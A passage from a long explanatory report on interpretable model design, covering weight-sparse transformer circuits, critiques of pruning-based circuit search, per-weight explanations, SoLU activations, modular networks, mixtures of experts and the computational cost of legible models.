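|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short flat list | 1 | 10 | 0.10 | One | One |
| Short nested list | 2 | 10 | 0.20 | Two | Two |
| Long nested list | 2 | 40 | 0.05 | One | Two |
| Flat list after a comment that contains an extra bracket | 2 | 12 | 0.17 | Two | One |

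The last two rows list mistakes that someone could predict from the circuit before seeing the model make them. Gao and colleagues tried both kinds of text, and the model made both mistakes. Dense models of similar ability also failed on long lists, so that weakness doesn't come from sparsity.

These predictions are better evidence of faithfulness than the size of the circuit. The search for the circuit didn't use these unusual lists, and in the long-list test the full model, with every node on, failed too. If the explanation had described only a pruned copy of the model, we would have had little reason to expect the full model to fail in the same way.

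Even so, this circuit is much less tidy than the one for quotation marks. Gao and colleagues merged some parts that seemed redundant, and they warn that doing this carelessly can hide superposition. The six channels in their explanation have 283 edges to the rest of the network, and another 59 units they left out have 1,217 more. They only partly explain a third circuit, which tracks whether a variable is a set or a string and has 100 outside edges.

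Gao and colleagues chose all three tasks because they looked simple. For harder tasks, they report that concepts are often still "smeared" across several nodes that also have other functions, though less than in dense models. Some nodes can't be described as on or off. One in the bracket circuit, for example, has three levels, which represent being outside any list, inside one list and inside two.

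### Circuits that the model doesn't use

In February 2026 a researcher in Anthropic's fellowship programme repeated the experiment with models trained on simple English stories. The models were tested on three tasks: choosing "he" or "she" to match a name, working out which of two people a pronoun refers to, and choosing between a question mark and a full stop. In the first two tasks the sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense model. In the third, only two of the sparse models did, and the difference was smaller. The researcher measured circuit size in nodes, so the advantage of sparse models isn't just a result of counting edges.

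The circuits also looked interpretable, but several tests suggested that they misdescribed the models. In one test, the researcher changed the pronoun task so that the right answer was "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's name, a nonsense rule that no sensible language model would have learned from stories. The search still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that gave the "right" answer more than 95 percent of the time. It is somewhat reassuring that the real pronoun task needed fewer nodes, about 10, but 30 is still a very small circuit for something the model doesn't do.

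Some nodes changed roles when the rest of the model was pruned, or turned off. One was active on women's names in the pruned model and on men's names in the full model. Another distinguished questions from statements only in the pruned model. One attention head attended strongly to the name in the sentence in the full model, but equally to every token in the pruned model. The pruned circuit still worked only because its remaining nodes were almost inactive on everything except names. Someone who studied only that circuit would have missed how the full model finds the name.

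The most worrying result came from the task with two people. In "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", the next word should be "him", for Leo. The search used only sentences that pair a man with a woman, so two rules would work equally well:

- Match the first person's gender.
- Choose the opposite of the second person's gender.

If the second person is Samuel instead of Mia, the first rule still gives "him" but the second gives "her". The full model was right 81 percent of the time when both people had the same gender, so it can't have relied on the second rule alone. The researcher ran the search 100 times from different random starting points and kept the 77 circuits that did well on the original sentences. Many of them almost always failed on the new sentences.

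A search can produce such circuits because it chooses among an enormous number of combinations. Another researcher suggested that the search can turn off important nodes whose effects cancel out. Transformers also rescale their activations at several points to keep their size steady. With most nodes off, the activations shrink, so the rescaling amplifies whatever remains, and a few nodes can have an effect that would take many in the full model. When the replication kept the scale the same as in the full model, the circuits became much larger. In the two-person task, this change made a larger model's circuits generalise better and a smaller model's circuits generalise worse.

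These failures may not apply to OpenAI's circuits. The replication turned nodes off by setting them to zero, because this gave smaller circuits than mean ablation. The researcher later thought mean ablation might have been more faithful, though it would have taken about 100 nodes to explain something as simple as matching a pronoun to a name. The results show that this way of pruning can be misleading, but as the researcher pointed out, they aren't evidence against sparse training. A sparse model could contain a readable circuit, and the search could still return a smaller, false one instead.

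### Comparisons with stricter tests

The natural next step is to test whether sparse models still have smaller circuits when the search has fewer ways to produce misleading results. One suggestion from the discussion of the replication is to turn off many different subsets of the supposedly irrelevant nodes, including subsets chosen to disrupt the circuit as much as possible. If a circuit still works in all these tests, its success can't depend on turning off one particular combination of nodes.

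For the image classifiers, Zhang required the search to reproduce each classifier's own decisions, including its mistakes, and limited rescaling so that the remaining nodes didn't become too influential. Zhang then compared only circuits that reproduced their classifiers equally well. In the dense classifier, the average circuit for one class of image, such as alligators, contained 15 percent of the nodes. In the main comparison, the pruned classifiers' circuits were 0.6 to 0.8 percentage points larger. Without the limit on rescaling, they looked smaller than they should have. If a similar bias favours sparse training in language models, the figure of 16 is too high, but Zhang's experiment can't show by how much because its classifiers became sparse only after training.

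In *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) did train a sparse language model from the start. It had the architecture of GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model, and about 68 percent of the weights in its main layers were zero. They looked for the circuits behind four tasks using a different search method, which ranks units by their estimated effect on the answer. In two of the tasks, removing the circuit made almost no difference or even improved the model's performance. Either the model had other ways to do those tasks or the search had picked units that it didn't rely on. Keeping a third of the weights is a much weaker test of sparsity than keeping a thousandth, as OpenAI's sparsest models do, so the result may not apply to them.

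Yan and colleagues had more success with an ordinary GPT-2 Small. They approximated each of its main matrices as the product of two sparse ones, then adjusted the remaining weights to recover most of the lost performance. Removing the resulting circuits impaired the model on all four tasks. If this result holds up, developers might get some of the benefits of sparse connections without training a sparse model, which would weaken the case for interpretable design.

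The same sparse and dense models can appear to share circuits or not, depending on how researchers identify and compare the circuits. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained dense and sparse models to choose the next step in short logical proofs. The most important attention heads in a dense model overlapped heavily with those in a model with 75 percent of its weights at zero. But many heads had tied scores, and the overlap fell sharply when the ties were broken at random. When they compared groups of connections instead, the overlap was low and sometimes close to chance.

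Sheng and Fu also found some evidence that different circuits in a sparse model really do different jobs. To prove "p and q, or r" from p and q, the model has to prove "p and q" and then add "or r". They removed the components that appeared in the circuits for such combined proofs but not in the circuits for the simple steps. The model became worse at combined proofs but kept most of its accuracy on the simple steps.

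### Explaining one weight at a time

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) avoided the problems of pruning by removing only a single weight, which left the model almost intact. They recorded where in a large body of text the model's predictions changed most and gave those passages to another language model, which wrote up to 100 short rules for when the weight matters, such as "the current token is *import* or *from*".

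They scored each rule by removing the weight everywhere and then restoring it in only some places. A good rule should account for most of the damage, and the places where the rule doesn't apply should account for very little. Suppose that removing a weight raises the model's loss from 2.00 to 2.10:

- With the weight restored only where the rule applies, the loss falls to 2.01. The rule's *recovery* is 1 − 0.01/0.10, or 0.9.
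- With the weight restored only where the rule doesn't apply, the loss is 2.08. This gives an *inverse* of 1 − 0.08/0.10, or 0.2.

The score is the smaller of the recovery and 1 minus the inverse, which here is 0.8. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim counted a weight as interpretable if its best rule scored at least 0.75 and applied to at most half of the text. Without the second requirement, a rule that always applies would get a perfect recovery but give no information about the weight.

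They tested OpenAI's sparse model, a sparse and a dense model from the replication, and Pythia-70m, an ordinary dense model. A rule might merely fit the text that inspired it, so they tested it on new text too. The stricter of their two tests required a rule to do well reliably across ten separate samples. These are the percentages of nonzero weights that passed:

| Model | One new sample | Ten new samples |
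|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse model | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Replication, sparse | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Replication, dense | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, dense | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The conference abstract, *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, reports rates of 17 to 35 percent for sparse models and 5 to 9 percent for dense ones, which match the easier test. Under the stricter test, the rates fall by roughly half for sparse models and nearly to zero for dense ones.

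The two models from the replication make the fairest comparison, because they have the same architecture and were trained on the same stories. Sparsity raised the reliable rate from 1.5 to 9.6 percent. OpenAI's model had an even higher rate, but it was trained on Python, whose strict patterns may be easier to describe in short rules. The table also has no dense counterpart for it.

Single weights are sometimes more informative than single neurons. One neuron in OpenAI's model appears to detect numbers, but its nine incoming weights have separate rules, some of which cover numbers with one, two or three digits. Another weight, involved in closing quotation marks, stops the model from closing a string too early. No rule about the current token alone could describe this weight, and the best scored −0.98. The best rule that could also use the previous eight tokens scored 0.83.

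The last example also suggests that some weights failed only because the rules were too simple. The rules were short programs that checked nearby tokens, so they couldn't easily express an idea such as "this phrase refers to a person". A better language for rules might raise the percentages. The percentages varied by up to about 30 points depending on which language model wrote the rules. Sparse models still scored higher than dense ones with all four of the language models that Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim tried.

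However, their rules describe only when a weight matters, not what it does. Even by this weaker standard, 85 percent of the nonzero weights in OpenAI's model had no reliable explanation. Many of those weights have very little effect individually, but about three-quarters of the high-impact weights in the sparse models also lacked a reliable explanation.

### What remains unknown about large models

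Together, the experiments are fairly strong evidence that having few connections makes a small language model easier to understand. They use different methods, and the study of single weights doesn't depend on the search criticised in the replication. For a narrow purpose, such as predicting when a sparse model will close the wrong number of brackets, a person can understand the model well enough to be right about untested cases.

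Finding a hidden goal would be much harder, even in a small model. Gao and colleagues began every search with a task and examples of it, but nobody can write examples of a goal they don't know exists. Researchers would have to start from the weights and follow the connections outwards. Gao and colleagues think this might be possible for the quotation-mark circuit, which has 41 edges, but doubt it for the bracket circuit, which has 1,500. Counting brackets is also far simpler than pursuing a goal.

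Gao and colleagues couldn't keep their models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and Barez and colleagues still list this as an unsolved problem in 2026. In his forum post *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Leo Gao hopes eventually to train a fully interpretable model at about the level of GPT-3, rather than a readable version of the most capable systems, mainly to teach researchers how such models work. Daniel Kokotajlo, who writes forecasts about AI, asked in reply how the method would scale to larger circuits, since the goals and principles behind a model's important decisions presumably involve far more than two neurons and two attention channels.

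Larger models may reuse the mechanisms that researchers find in small ones. The dense models that made the same mistake with long lists are slight evidence of this. If reuse is common, people could learn what to look for in bigger models by studying a readable model of moderate size. But Gao and colleagues also think capable models may do complex things in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description", as Hendrycks and Hiscott expect.

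Even on the optimistic view, Gao and colleagues expect the circuits for complex behaviour to be so large that people may need other AI systems to interpret them. Those systems could produce plausible explanations much faster than people can check them. The replication detected false circuits partly because its tasks were simple enough for a person to see the right answer. Most of what a highly capable model does won't be that simple.

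## Point in dispute: do sparse activations and modules make a model readable?

Developers have also tried milder constraints that, unlike weight sparsity, keep most of a network's weights. Some limit how many units are active at once, and others divide the network into parts. These designs have made many individual components easier to label. But each constrains only part of the network, so the complexity may have moved to the rest.

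### Neurons that compete

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, describe an attempt at Anthropic to make more neurons in a language model stand for a single concept. They replaced the function that turns a neuron's sum into its activation. Functions like ReLU treat every neuron separately, but the new function, SoLU, makes the neurons in a layer compete:

SoLU(*x*)<sub>*i*</sub> = *x*<sub>*i*</sub> × exp(*x*<sub>*i*</sub>) / (exp(*x*<sub>1</sub>) + … + exp(*x*<sub>*n*</sub>))

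Here *x*<sub>*i*</sub> is the sum for neuron *i*, and exp(*x*) is about 2.718 raised to the power *x*. The fraction is the neuron's share of a fixed total of 1. Because exp(*x*) grows quickly, the neurons with the largest sums get almost all of the total.

Suppose four neurons have sums of 4, 1, 4 and 1. Since exp(4) is about 54.6 and exp(1) is about 2.7, the bottom of the fraction is about 114.6. The neurons with large sums each get a share of 0.476, and the others get 0.024 each. Multiplying the sums by the shares gives activations of 1.91, 0.02, 1.91 and 0.02. This increases the ratio of the large values to the small ones from 4 to about 80.

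SoLU also weakens a concept less if the concept has a neuron to itself. A concept that gives one neuron a sum of 4 and three others a sum of 0 produces an activation of 3.79. A concept spread evenly over the four neurons, with a sum of 1 in each, produces an activation of only 0.25 in each. Training therefore favours storing important concepts in single neurons.

To test this, the researchers compared models with and without SoLU at five sizes and judged 60 neurons from each model. A judge saw about 20 passages of text that strongly activated a neuron and had one or two minutes to look for a rule that described them, such as "any phrase relating to music". The neuron passed if a single rule covered at least 80 percent of its strongest activations. Some of the researchers acted as the judges, but they didn't know which model a neuron came from.

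In the models with up to 40 layers, SoLU raised the share of neurons that passed from about 35 percent to about 60 percent. In the 64-layer model, with 50 billion parameters, the share was 42 percent with SoLU and 33 percent without it. This difference of about 5 neurons out of 60 could easily be chance. The researchers don't know why the benefit shrank. One possibility they mention is that neurons in larger models represent more sophisticated concepts, which take more than two minutes to recognise.

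SoLU did help the researchers explore their models. They had made almost no progress in understanding the earliest neurons in ordinary models, but in SoLU models they found, for example, separate neurons for the word "die" in German, Dutch and Afrikaans.

### How superposition may have got back in

SoLU by itself made the models perform like ordinary models 30 to 50 percent smaller, and the drop was greater for larger models. The researchers fixed this by adding *layer normalisation* after SoLU. This step subtracts the average activation from each activation and divides the results by their standard deviation, which keeps the overall size of the activations about the same. With it, every SoLU model performed like an ordinary model between 0.95 and 1.05 times its size, and the differences were probably noise.

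They had added the step because they thought it might keep the activations at a better scale for training. They later came to suspect that it also undid part of what SoLU does. The reason is visible in a small example:

| Sums | After SoLU | After layer normalisation |
|---|---|---|
| (4, 0, 0, 0) | (3.79, 0, 0, 0) | (1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58) |
| (4, 1, 4, 1) | (1.91, 0.02, 1.91, 0.02) | (1, −1, 1, −1) |
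| (1, −1, 1, −1) | (0.44, −0.06, 0.44, −0.06) | (1, −1, 1, −1) |

SoLU makes the activations in the last row less than a quarter as large as those in the row above. Layer normalisation then makes the two rows identical. A concept spread thinly over many neurons can therefore still affect the next layer at full strength, as long as no other neuron is strongly active. But the researchers interpreted the activations *before* normalisation, where such a concept is easy to overlook.

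They found some direct evidence of this in a neuron that seemed to represent the words "left" and "right". One of the researchers sorted about a thousand passages by whether they fitted that description. Among passages that activated the neuron only weakly, far more were unrelated to the description after normalisation than before it. He did not sort them blind, so the result could be biased. The recovery in performance is also what one would expect if the models needed superposition and had found a way to use it again.

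If this explanation is right, SoLU made some concepts easier to find by giving them their own neurons, but it may have made others harder to find than in an ordinary model. Elhage and colleagues worried that researchers who looked only at the SoLU activations would wrongly believe they had understood everything. That would be a minor problem for someone who wants to know what a particular neuron does, but a serious one for someone who needs to rule out a hidden goal.

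The researchers have since lost confidence in their test too. It used only the passages that activated each neuron most strongly, but a neuron can represent one concept when strongly active and several others when weakly active. The researchers had hoped that neurons that were clear at high activations would usually be clear in general, but later experiments made them doubt this, especially for designs that encourage clear high activations, such as SoLU.

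Anthropic's next major attempt did not change the model's design. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) trained a sparse autoencoder on a one-layer transformer and extracted a large number of interpretable concepts from the transformer. Other researchers have continued to work on model design. Besides weight-sparse training, Barez and colleagues list methods that train models to have sparse features or sparse attention.

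### Separate parts and separate jobs

A large model has millions of neurons, so even if each one were easy to label, people would need some way to organise the labels. Modules could provide one, if each module did something people could describe.

A network has *structural modularity* when it has many connections within its parts and few between them. It has *functional modularity* when each part does a separate job. Developers can impose structural modularity just by removing connections, but people who want to study one part at a time need functional modularity. For example, Clune and colleagues' networks, which were penalized for connections, separated the left and right inputs more often than they developed a unit for each half.

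Béna and Goodman (2021), in *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, tested how much structural modularity it takes to produce functional modularity. They built networks from two modules of 100 neurons, each of which received a picture of a different handwritten digit. The network had to name the digit in one picture if both digits were odd or both were even, and otherwise the digit in the other picture. The modules can divide this task by each recognising its own digit and passing on only whether it is odd or even, a single bit of information.

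They varied *p*, the fraction of possible connections between the modules that the network could use. For two equal modules with every internal connection in place, the modularity score is

*Q* = (1 − *p*) / (2(1 + *p*))

so *Q* is 0 when the modules are fully connected to each other and approaches 0.5 as the connections between them disappear. They measured a module's specialisation as

(own − other) / (own + other)

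where "own" is how strongly the module is linked to its own digit and "other" is how strongly it is linked to the other module's digit. For example, if a simple classifier can identify a module's own digit from its activity 90 percent of the time and the other digit 30 percent of the time, the score is 0.6/1.2, or 0.5. If it identifies both equally well, the score is 0.

Béna and Goodman measured these links in three ways. On two of the measures, specialisation began to rise only when *Q* was above 0.49, with less than 1 percent of the connections between the modules remaining. On the third, it rose earlier, but only slightly until *Q* was above about 0.4. One percent is still 100 connections in each direction, though the modules need to send only one bit. At 10 percent, *Q* is already 0.41, so a network can look very modular in a wiring diagram while both modules carry information about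 both digits.

Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, looked for other conditions that affect specialisation. When both modules received both pictures, they specialised mainly if each was too small to recognise two digits. They also specialised less when the two digits tended to match, so that knowing one revealed a lot about the other.

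They also found that specialisation can change during a single computation. In some tests, modules first specialised in their own digits and then lost much of that specialisation as they exchanged information. A label such as "the module for the left digit" could therefore be right at one moment and wrong a few steps later.

These networks are tiny, so the exact thresholds may not apply to larger ones. The conditions are still discouraging for language models, which have plenty of capacity and learn from text in which subjects overlap, as they do in a history of medicine.

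*Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* (2026) suggests that controlling when a module is active may work better than controlling how it is connected. It reports that concentrating a network's weights inside its modules reduced accuracy and still didn't give the modules meaningful roles. Its alternative rewards a network for using few modules on any one input and different modules on different inputs. The modules' activity then corresponded to the classes of input, and accuracy stayed close to normal.

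### What experts do in a mixture of experts

Many large language models already activate only some of their parts at a time. In a *mixture-of-experts* model, the layers of ordinary neurons are split into separate groups called experts. A small network called the *router* scores the experts for each token, and only the few with the highest scores process it. Qwen3-30B-A3B, for example, uses 8 of the 128 experts in a layer for each token. Developers adopted this design to save computation, so any improvement in readability would be a by-product.

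*Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson, 2025) tested how dividing a network into experts affects superposition, using toy networks that had to store 100 concepts in 20 units. One network was dense, and the others divided the units among 4, 10 or 20 experts. The dense network stored the most concepts per unit, and networks with more experts stored progressively fewer. Splitting the units helps because concepts in different experts can't interfere with each other.

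The separation wasn't complete, though. In another test, with ten experts per network, 461 of 1,000 experts stored no concept cleanly. When the researchers set up the router so that each expert started with its own concepts, the number fell to 335.

Chaudhari and colleagues suggest that mixtures of experts may be more interpretable "without sacrificing performance", but their toy mixtures, though clearer, reconstructed the concepts less accurately than the dense network at every level of sparsity they tried. The gap in loss was roughly 0.03 to 0.08 and shrank as the number of experts grew.

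A theoretical example in their paper shows how most of the difficult work can move from the experts to the router. If no more than a few concepts are ever present at once, developers could create one expert for every combination, and each expert could store its concepts without overlap. With 100 concepts and at most five present at a time, this would take about 75 million experts. Anyone could understand a single expert, but the router would have to identify which concepts were present in order to choose one.

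*The Expert Strikes Back* (Herbst, Wermter and Lee, 2026) looked for the same effect in 12 real language models. It tested how well a simple classifier could detect each of 58 concepts, such as parts of speech and features of computer code, from a single neuron. Neurons in experts did consistently better than neurons in dense models, often with near-perfect scores. The advantage was larger in models that used a smaller share of their experts at a time. OLMoE-1B-7B, which uses about 1 billion parameters per token, also had this advantage over a dense model that uses 7 billion.

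The comparison probably makes the experts look somewhat better than they are. Herbst and colleagues tested each expert only on tokens that the router had sent to it, so the router had already done part of the sorting. Suppose a neuron is active on every closing bracket, and the router sends its expert only text in LaTeX, a language for typesetting documents. The neuron would look like a perfect detector of closing brackets in LaTeX, although it can't distinguish LaTeX from other text. Herbst and colleagues also used the best expert in the best layer for each concept, which favors models with many experts because they offer far more candidates.

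They then tried to describe whole experts. One language model read the passages on which an expert had the largest effect and wrote a one-sentence label. Another used the label to pick out text on which the expert was active. Most labels scored above 0.8, where 1 is perfect. The roles were often very narrow. One expert closes brackets in LaTeX, and another handles the names of Iranian provinces, counties and districts.

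To check whether the labels described what the experts do, Herbst and colleagues wrote new sentences that should make a particular expert favour a particular word. The expert was usually among the eight that contributed most to that word, and sometimes it was first. But the model in this test uses only eight experts per layer for each token, so a place in the top eight shows little more than that the router chose the expert. The better evidence is that in 80 percent of cases, the router didn't choose the expert for sentences written for other experts.

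An expert can contain millions of weights, and a one-sentence label doesn't explain how they work together. It only roughly describes the expert's purpose, as "adder" does for part of a microprocessor. Such labels would still be valuable if people could understand a model's knowledge of a subject by studying a few experts, but ordinary mixtures of experts don't seem to divide that way.

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Specialization*, gave three models questions from nine broad subject areas and ranked the experts in each layer by how strongly the router favoured them. To measure the overlap between two subjects' lists of top experts, they divided the number of experts on both lists by the number on at least one list. Two lists of eight with seven experts in common would score 7/9, or about 0.78. The overall score was about 0.87 in all three models. They call the experts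 that the router favours in nearly every subject a "standing committee".

Their method may exaggerate the overlap, because they normally recorded the router's scores at the last token of each question, where multiple-choice questions about law and chemistry may look much the same. But the finding fits well with the labels from Herbst and colleagues, who also concluded that experts mostly perform narrow tasks and don't represent whole subjects. An expert that handles conjunctions or brackets would be used for every subject, since text on every subject contains them. Wang, Xu and colleagues also found that the committee mostly handles syntax and the structure of reasoning, while less-used experts hold knowledge of particular subjects.

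The two studies therefore disagree less than their titles suggest. Experts do specialise, but someone checking all the information a model has about viruses can't look only at a "virus module", because much of the relevant computation happens in experts that the model uses for everything.

### Training a model to divide by subject

Developers could try to fix this by training each expert on a labelled subject, such as mathematics or biology. But someone would have to label the training data, and the fixed list of subjects might not suit the model or its later uses. Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026), in *EMO*, found a way to encourage the same kind of division without labels. Their method uses the fact that a document is usually about one subject throughout:

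1. For each document, average the router's scores for every expert over all the tokens.
2. Put the experts with the highest averages in a pool for that document.
3. Make every token in the document choose its experts from the pool.

Different documents can have different pools of experts. The size of the pool varies at random, from 8 experts to all 127 that the router can choose, so that the model learns to work with pools of different sizes. One additional expert is always active.

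They trained a 14-billion-parameter model in this way, and a standard mixture of experts with the same architecture and data. To test for functional modularity, they picked the experts that the router favoured for a subject and deleted the others. With a quarter of the experts left, EMO's scores fell by about 1 percentage point and the standard model's by about 10. With an eighth left, they fell by about 3 and 15 points. They also report that groups of experts in EMO correspond to subjects such as mathematics and code, while experts in the standard model correspond to things like prepositions and punctuation.

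Wang, Bhagia and Min say that the full model matches the standard one, though it scored slightly lower on four of their five sets of tests. The largest drop was 1.9 points, on school mathematics problems. On general knowledge questions, it scored 0.4 points higher.

EMO is good evidence that developers can train for functional modularity in a fairly large model, but the test involved deleting experts rather than understanding them. A quarter of the experts still contain roughly 3 billion weights, and nothing in the method makes those weights easier to read. The test also shows only that the chosen experts are *sufficient* for a subject. The deleted experts may also contain a good deal of knowledge about it, so anyone trying to confirm that a model has no dangerous knowledge of viruses would still have to check every expert. So far, the main benefit is that people have a better idea of where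 to look first.

### Comparing the constraints

The tests in these experiments measure different things, so nobody can rank the designs by a single score. The costs and results are still worth setting side by side:

| Design | Size of model | Capability cost | Test of interpretability | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SoLU alone | Several sizes | Like a model 30–50% smaller | Informal inspection | Neurons seemed much clearer |
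| SoLU with layer normalisation | Up to 50 billion parameters | None detectable | One rule for a neuron's strongest activations | About 35% of neurons rose to 60%, but 33% to only 42% in the largest model |
| Two modules with few connections | 25 or 100 neurons per module | Lower accuracy with fewer connections | Whether each module specialises in its own digit | Strong only with very few connections |
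| Toy mixture of experts | 20 units | Loss about 0.03–0.08 higher | Concepts stored per unit | Fewer than in a dense network |
| Standard mixture of experts | Up to tens of billions of parameters | Not measured | Detecting concepts from single neurons, and labelling experts | Clearer neurons than in dense models, and mostly accurate labels |
| EMO | 14 billion parameters | From 1.9 points worse to 0.4 better | Scores with a quarter of the experts | Down 1 point, against 10 for a standard model |

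SoLU shows the trade-off between readability and performance most clearly, because the researchers tested the same constraint with and without a way around it. When the model had a way around the constraint, it lost no performance, but an unknown number of concepts probably stayed in superposition. Removing the workaround reduced performance to that of a model a third to a half smaller. The digit networks show a similar trade-off. A modest limit on connections left the modules' functions mixed together, and limits strict enough to separate them also lowered accuracy.

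Mixtures of experts are more readable than dense models and are also popular with developers who care only about performance. This apparent exception to the trade-off between readability and performance depends partly on comparing models with equal computation per token. On that basis, a mixture of experts usually has many more total parameters than a dense model, so it has room to store concepts separately. When Chaudhari and colleagues gave both kinds of toy network the same total number of parameters, the dense one performed better. Developers with enough memory for the extra parameters may therefore gain some readability while giving up little else, but the router, the attention layers and the combinations of experts remain as hard to explain as before.

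Weight sparsity constrains a model much more than SoLU does, because it restricts nearly every matrix and leaves fewer parts of the model that can absorb complexity. It also seems to improve readability more. SoLU multiplied the share of neurons that passed a lenient two-minute test by 1.7, at least in the smaller models. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim used a much stricter test, and in their closest comparison sparse training multiplied the share of weights with a reliable explanation by about six, though that share was still under 10 percent.

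## Point in dispute: how large is the capability cost, and who would pay it?

Gao and colleagues estimate that the weight-sparse models whose circuits people could draw need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar capability, both to train and to run. They don't expect anyone to build a leading model this way. How far the extra computation could be reduced depends on how much of it comes from sparsity itself and how much from today's training methods.

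### Where the cost comes from

AI chips get most of their speed from circuits that multiply whole blocks of numbers at once. On an H100, a common Nvidia chip, these circuits perform about 989 trillion operations a second, while the rest of the chip performs about 60 trillion. In a weight-sparse model, the few nonzero weights are scattered across each matrix, so a block is mostly zeros, and the chip multiplies them anyway.

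Developers could skip the zeros by using the slower, general-purpose circuits. If 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero, these circuits do a thousandth of the multiplications at about a sixteenth of the speed, so in theory they would finish about 60 times faster. By the same reasoning, skipping zeros should be faster whenever fewer than about 6 percent of the weights are nonzero. Gao and colleagues found that it was faster only below 1 percent, probably because fetching scattered numbers from memory also takes time.

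Skipping zeros speeds up training less than it speeds up running a finished model. For each weight matrix, a training step uses one multiplication to compute the layer's output, one to pass the error back to earlier layers, and one to work out how to adjust each weight. The first two use the sparse matrix, but the third multiplies two dense ones. If all three normally take equally long, skipping zeros can make training at most three times faster, unless developers find a way to approximate the third.

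New chips would help only up to a point. A chip for sparse models would need extra wiring to send each weight to the right place, which would take up space that a chip for dense models uses for arithmetic. Gao and colleagues therefore think that models with this kind of sparsity can never use hardware as efficiently as dense ones. A more regular pattern, with at least two zeros in every group of four weights, suits existing chips better but can at most double their speed.

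Other causes look easier to fix:

- Many neurons "die" during training, which means that they stop contributing anything, and the computation spent on them is wasted. Researchers might be able to restart them.
- Keeping the largest weights after every update may be a poor way to search for good connections.
- Training starts with a dense model and removes weights gradually, over as much as 80 percent of the run for the largest and sparsest models. In some experiments a much faster reduction worked about as well.
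- The training algorithm stores running averages for every weight, including the zeros. Discarding most of these averages made training worse, but some other algorithms need less memory.

Gao and colleagues think the engineering problems can be solved, but they prioritized quick experiments over efficiency, so they haven't shown how much the solutions would save. Barez and colleagues still describe the cost as high.

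Developers can also save computation by leaving some parts of a model dense. Gao and colleagues gave their models a dense table of how likely each token is to follow each other token. The table improved the models' predictions and is easy to understand because every entry has the same simple meaning. According to Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, the replication with simple stories combined a sparse core with a dense output layer and lost less capability than fully sparse training does. But a dense output layer is harder to read than a table of token pairs, so this saving may make the model less legible.

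### The frontier between capability and interpretability

Gao and colleagues compared their models on two measures, the loss on ordinary code and the average size of the circuits for their 20 tasks. Lower is better for both. The *capability-interpretability frontier* consists of the models that no other model beats on both measures at once. These invented numbers show how a model can move along the frontier or improve on it:

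| Model | Total weights | Nonzero weights | Loss | Edges in an average circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 million | 1 million | 1.40 | 200 |
| Sparser | 10 million | 300,000 | 1.50 | 80 |
| Wider | 40 million | 1 million | 1.35 | 120 |

Making a model sparser without changing its size gave it smaller circuits but worse predictions. Widening it while keeping the same number of nonzero weights improved both. A wider model has more places to put each nonzero weight, so training can find a better arrangement, and the average unit has fewer connections. Each tenfold increase in the number of places adds about 3.3 bits of information per nonzero weight, because the model can store information in the positions of its weights.

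Doubling a model's width roughly quadruples the size of its matrices, so a chip that multiplies zeros has to do about four times as much computation. The improvement in the frontier is real, but on current hardware it requires the computation developers were hoping to save.

Other uses of computation helped less. Training on more text improved the models' predictions but generally made the circuits larger. Allowing fewer units to be active at once helped at first, then made the trade-off worse. The effect of sparser weights depended on the measure used. At a fixed model size, they gave smaller circuits but generally made it harder to treat each node as simply on or off without harming performance.

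The frontier also covers only small models, since nobody has yet made the method work beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. The estimate of 100 to 1,000 therefore applies only to small legible models. There is no estimate yet for large ones because nobody has built one.

### From a cost to a delay

A cost of this kind is easier to judge as a delay. Suppose that the computation in the largest training runs grows by a factor *g* every year, and that a legible model needs *c* times as much as an equally capable dense one. Developers who can afford the dense model now will be able to afford the legible one after *t* years, when *g*<sup>*t*</sup> = *c*. This gives

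*t* = ln(*c*) / ln(*g*)

| Cost factor | Threefold growth a year | Fivefold growth | Fifteenfold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.1 years | 1.4 years | 0.9 years |
| 100 | 4.2 years | 2.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 1,000 | 6.3 years | 4.3 years | 2.6 years |

If the computation used for training grows fivefold each year, a legible model that needs a hundred times as much computation is about three years behind. The last column would apply if better training methods also made each unit of computation three times as effective every year, and worked as well for sparse models as for dense ones.

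The formula assumes that growth continues, someone spends as much on the legible model as others spend on the largest dense ones, and the model stays legible at that size. It also leaves out the price of using the model. Training runs grow partly because companies spend more on them, so a company that can afford to train the legible model in three years may still have to charge far more per answer than its competitors.

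Finally, the formula assumes a constant cost factor, but the factor might grow or shrink as models become more capable. Suppose it starts at 100 and doubles with every tenfold increase in the computation behind the best dense models. If that computation grows fivefold a year, the legible model falls another 0.3 years behind every year. If the factor halves instead, the delay shrinks by 0.3 years every year and takes almost ten years to disappear. In practice, the limits on sparse hardware would probably keep the delay from disappearing.

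There is a little evidence for each possibility. Korznikov and colleagues trained 35 toy transformers with different widths and different numbers of active neurons. Reducing the number of active neurons raised the loss by about the same percentage in narrow and wide models, which suggests that the penalty stays constant as models get wider. Their formula implies that a model with a tenth as many active neurons needs layers about 2.5 times as wide to compensate. But these models were small, and they had sparse activations, a milder constraint than sparse weights.

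Costs can grow with model size. SoLU, the activation function that makes neurons compete, harmed larger models more than smaller ones when used by itself. The best reason to expect the cost of sparse weights to shrink is that researchers have only just begun to make the training efficient. That work could reduce the cost substantially once, without changing how it grows afterwards. None of this evidence comes from models close to the leading ones, so it would be unwise to rely on any of the three possibilities.

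### A model sold as interpretable

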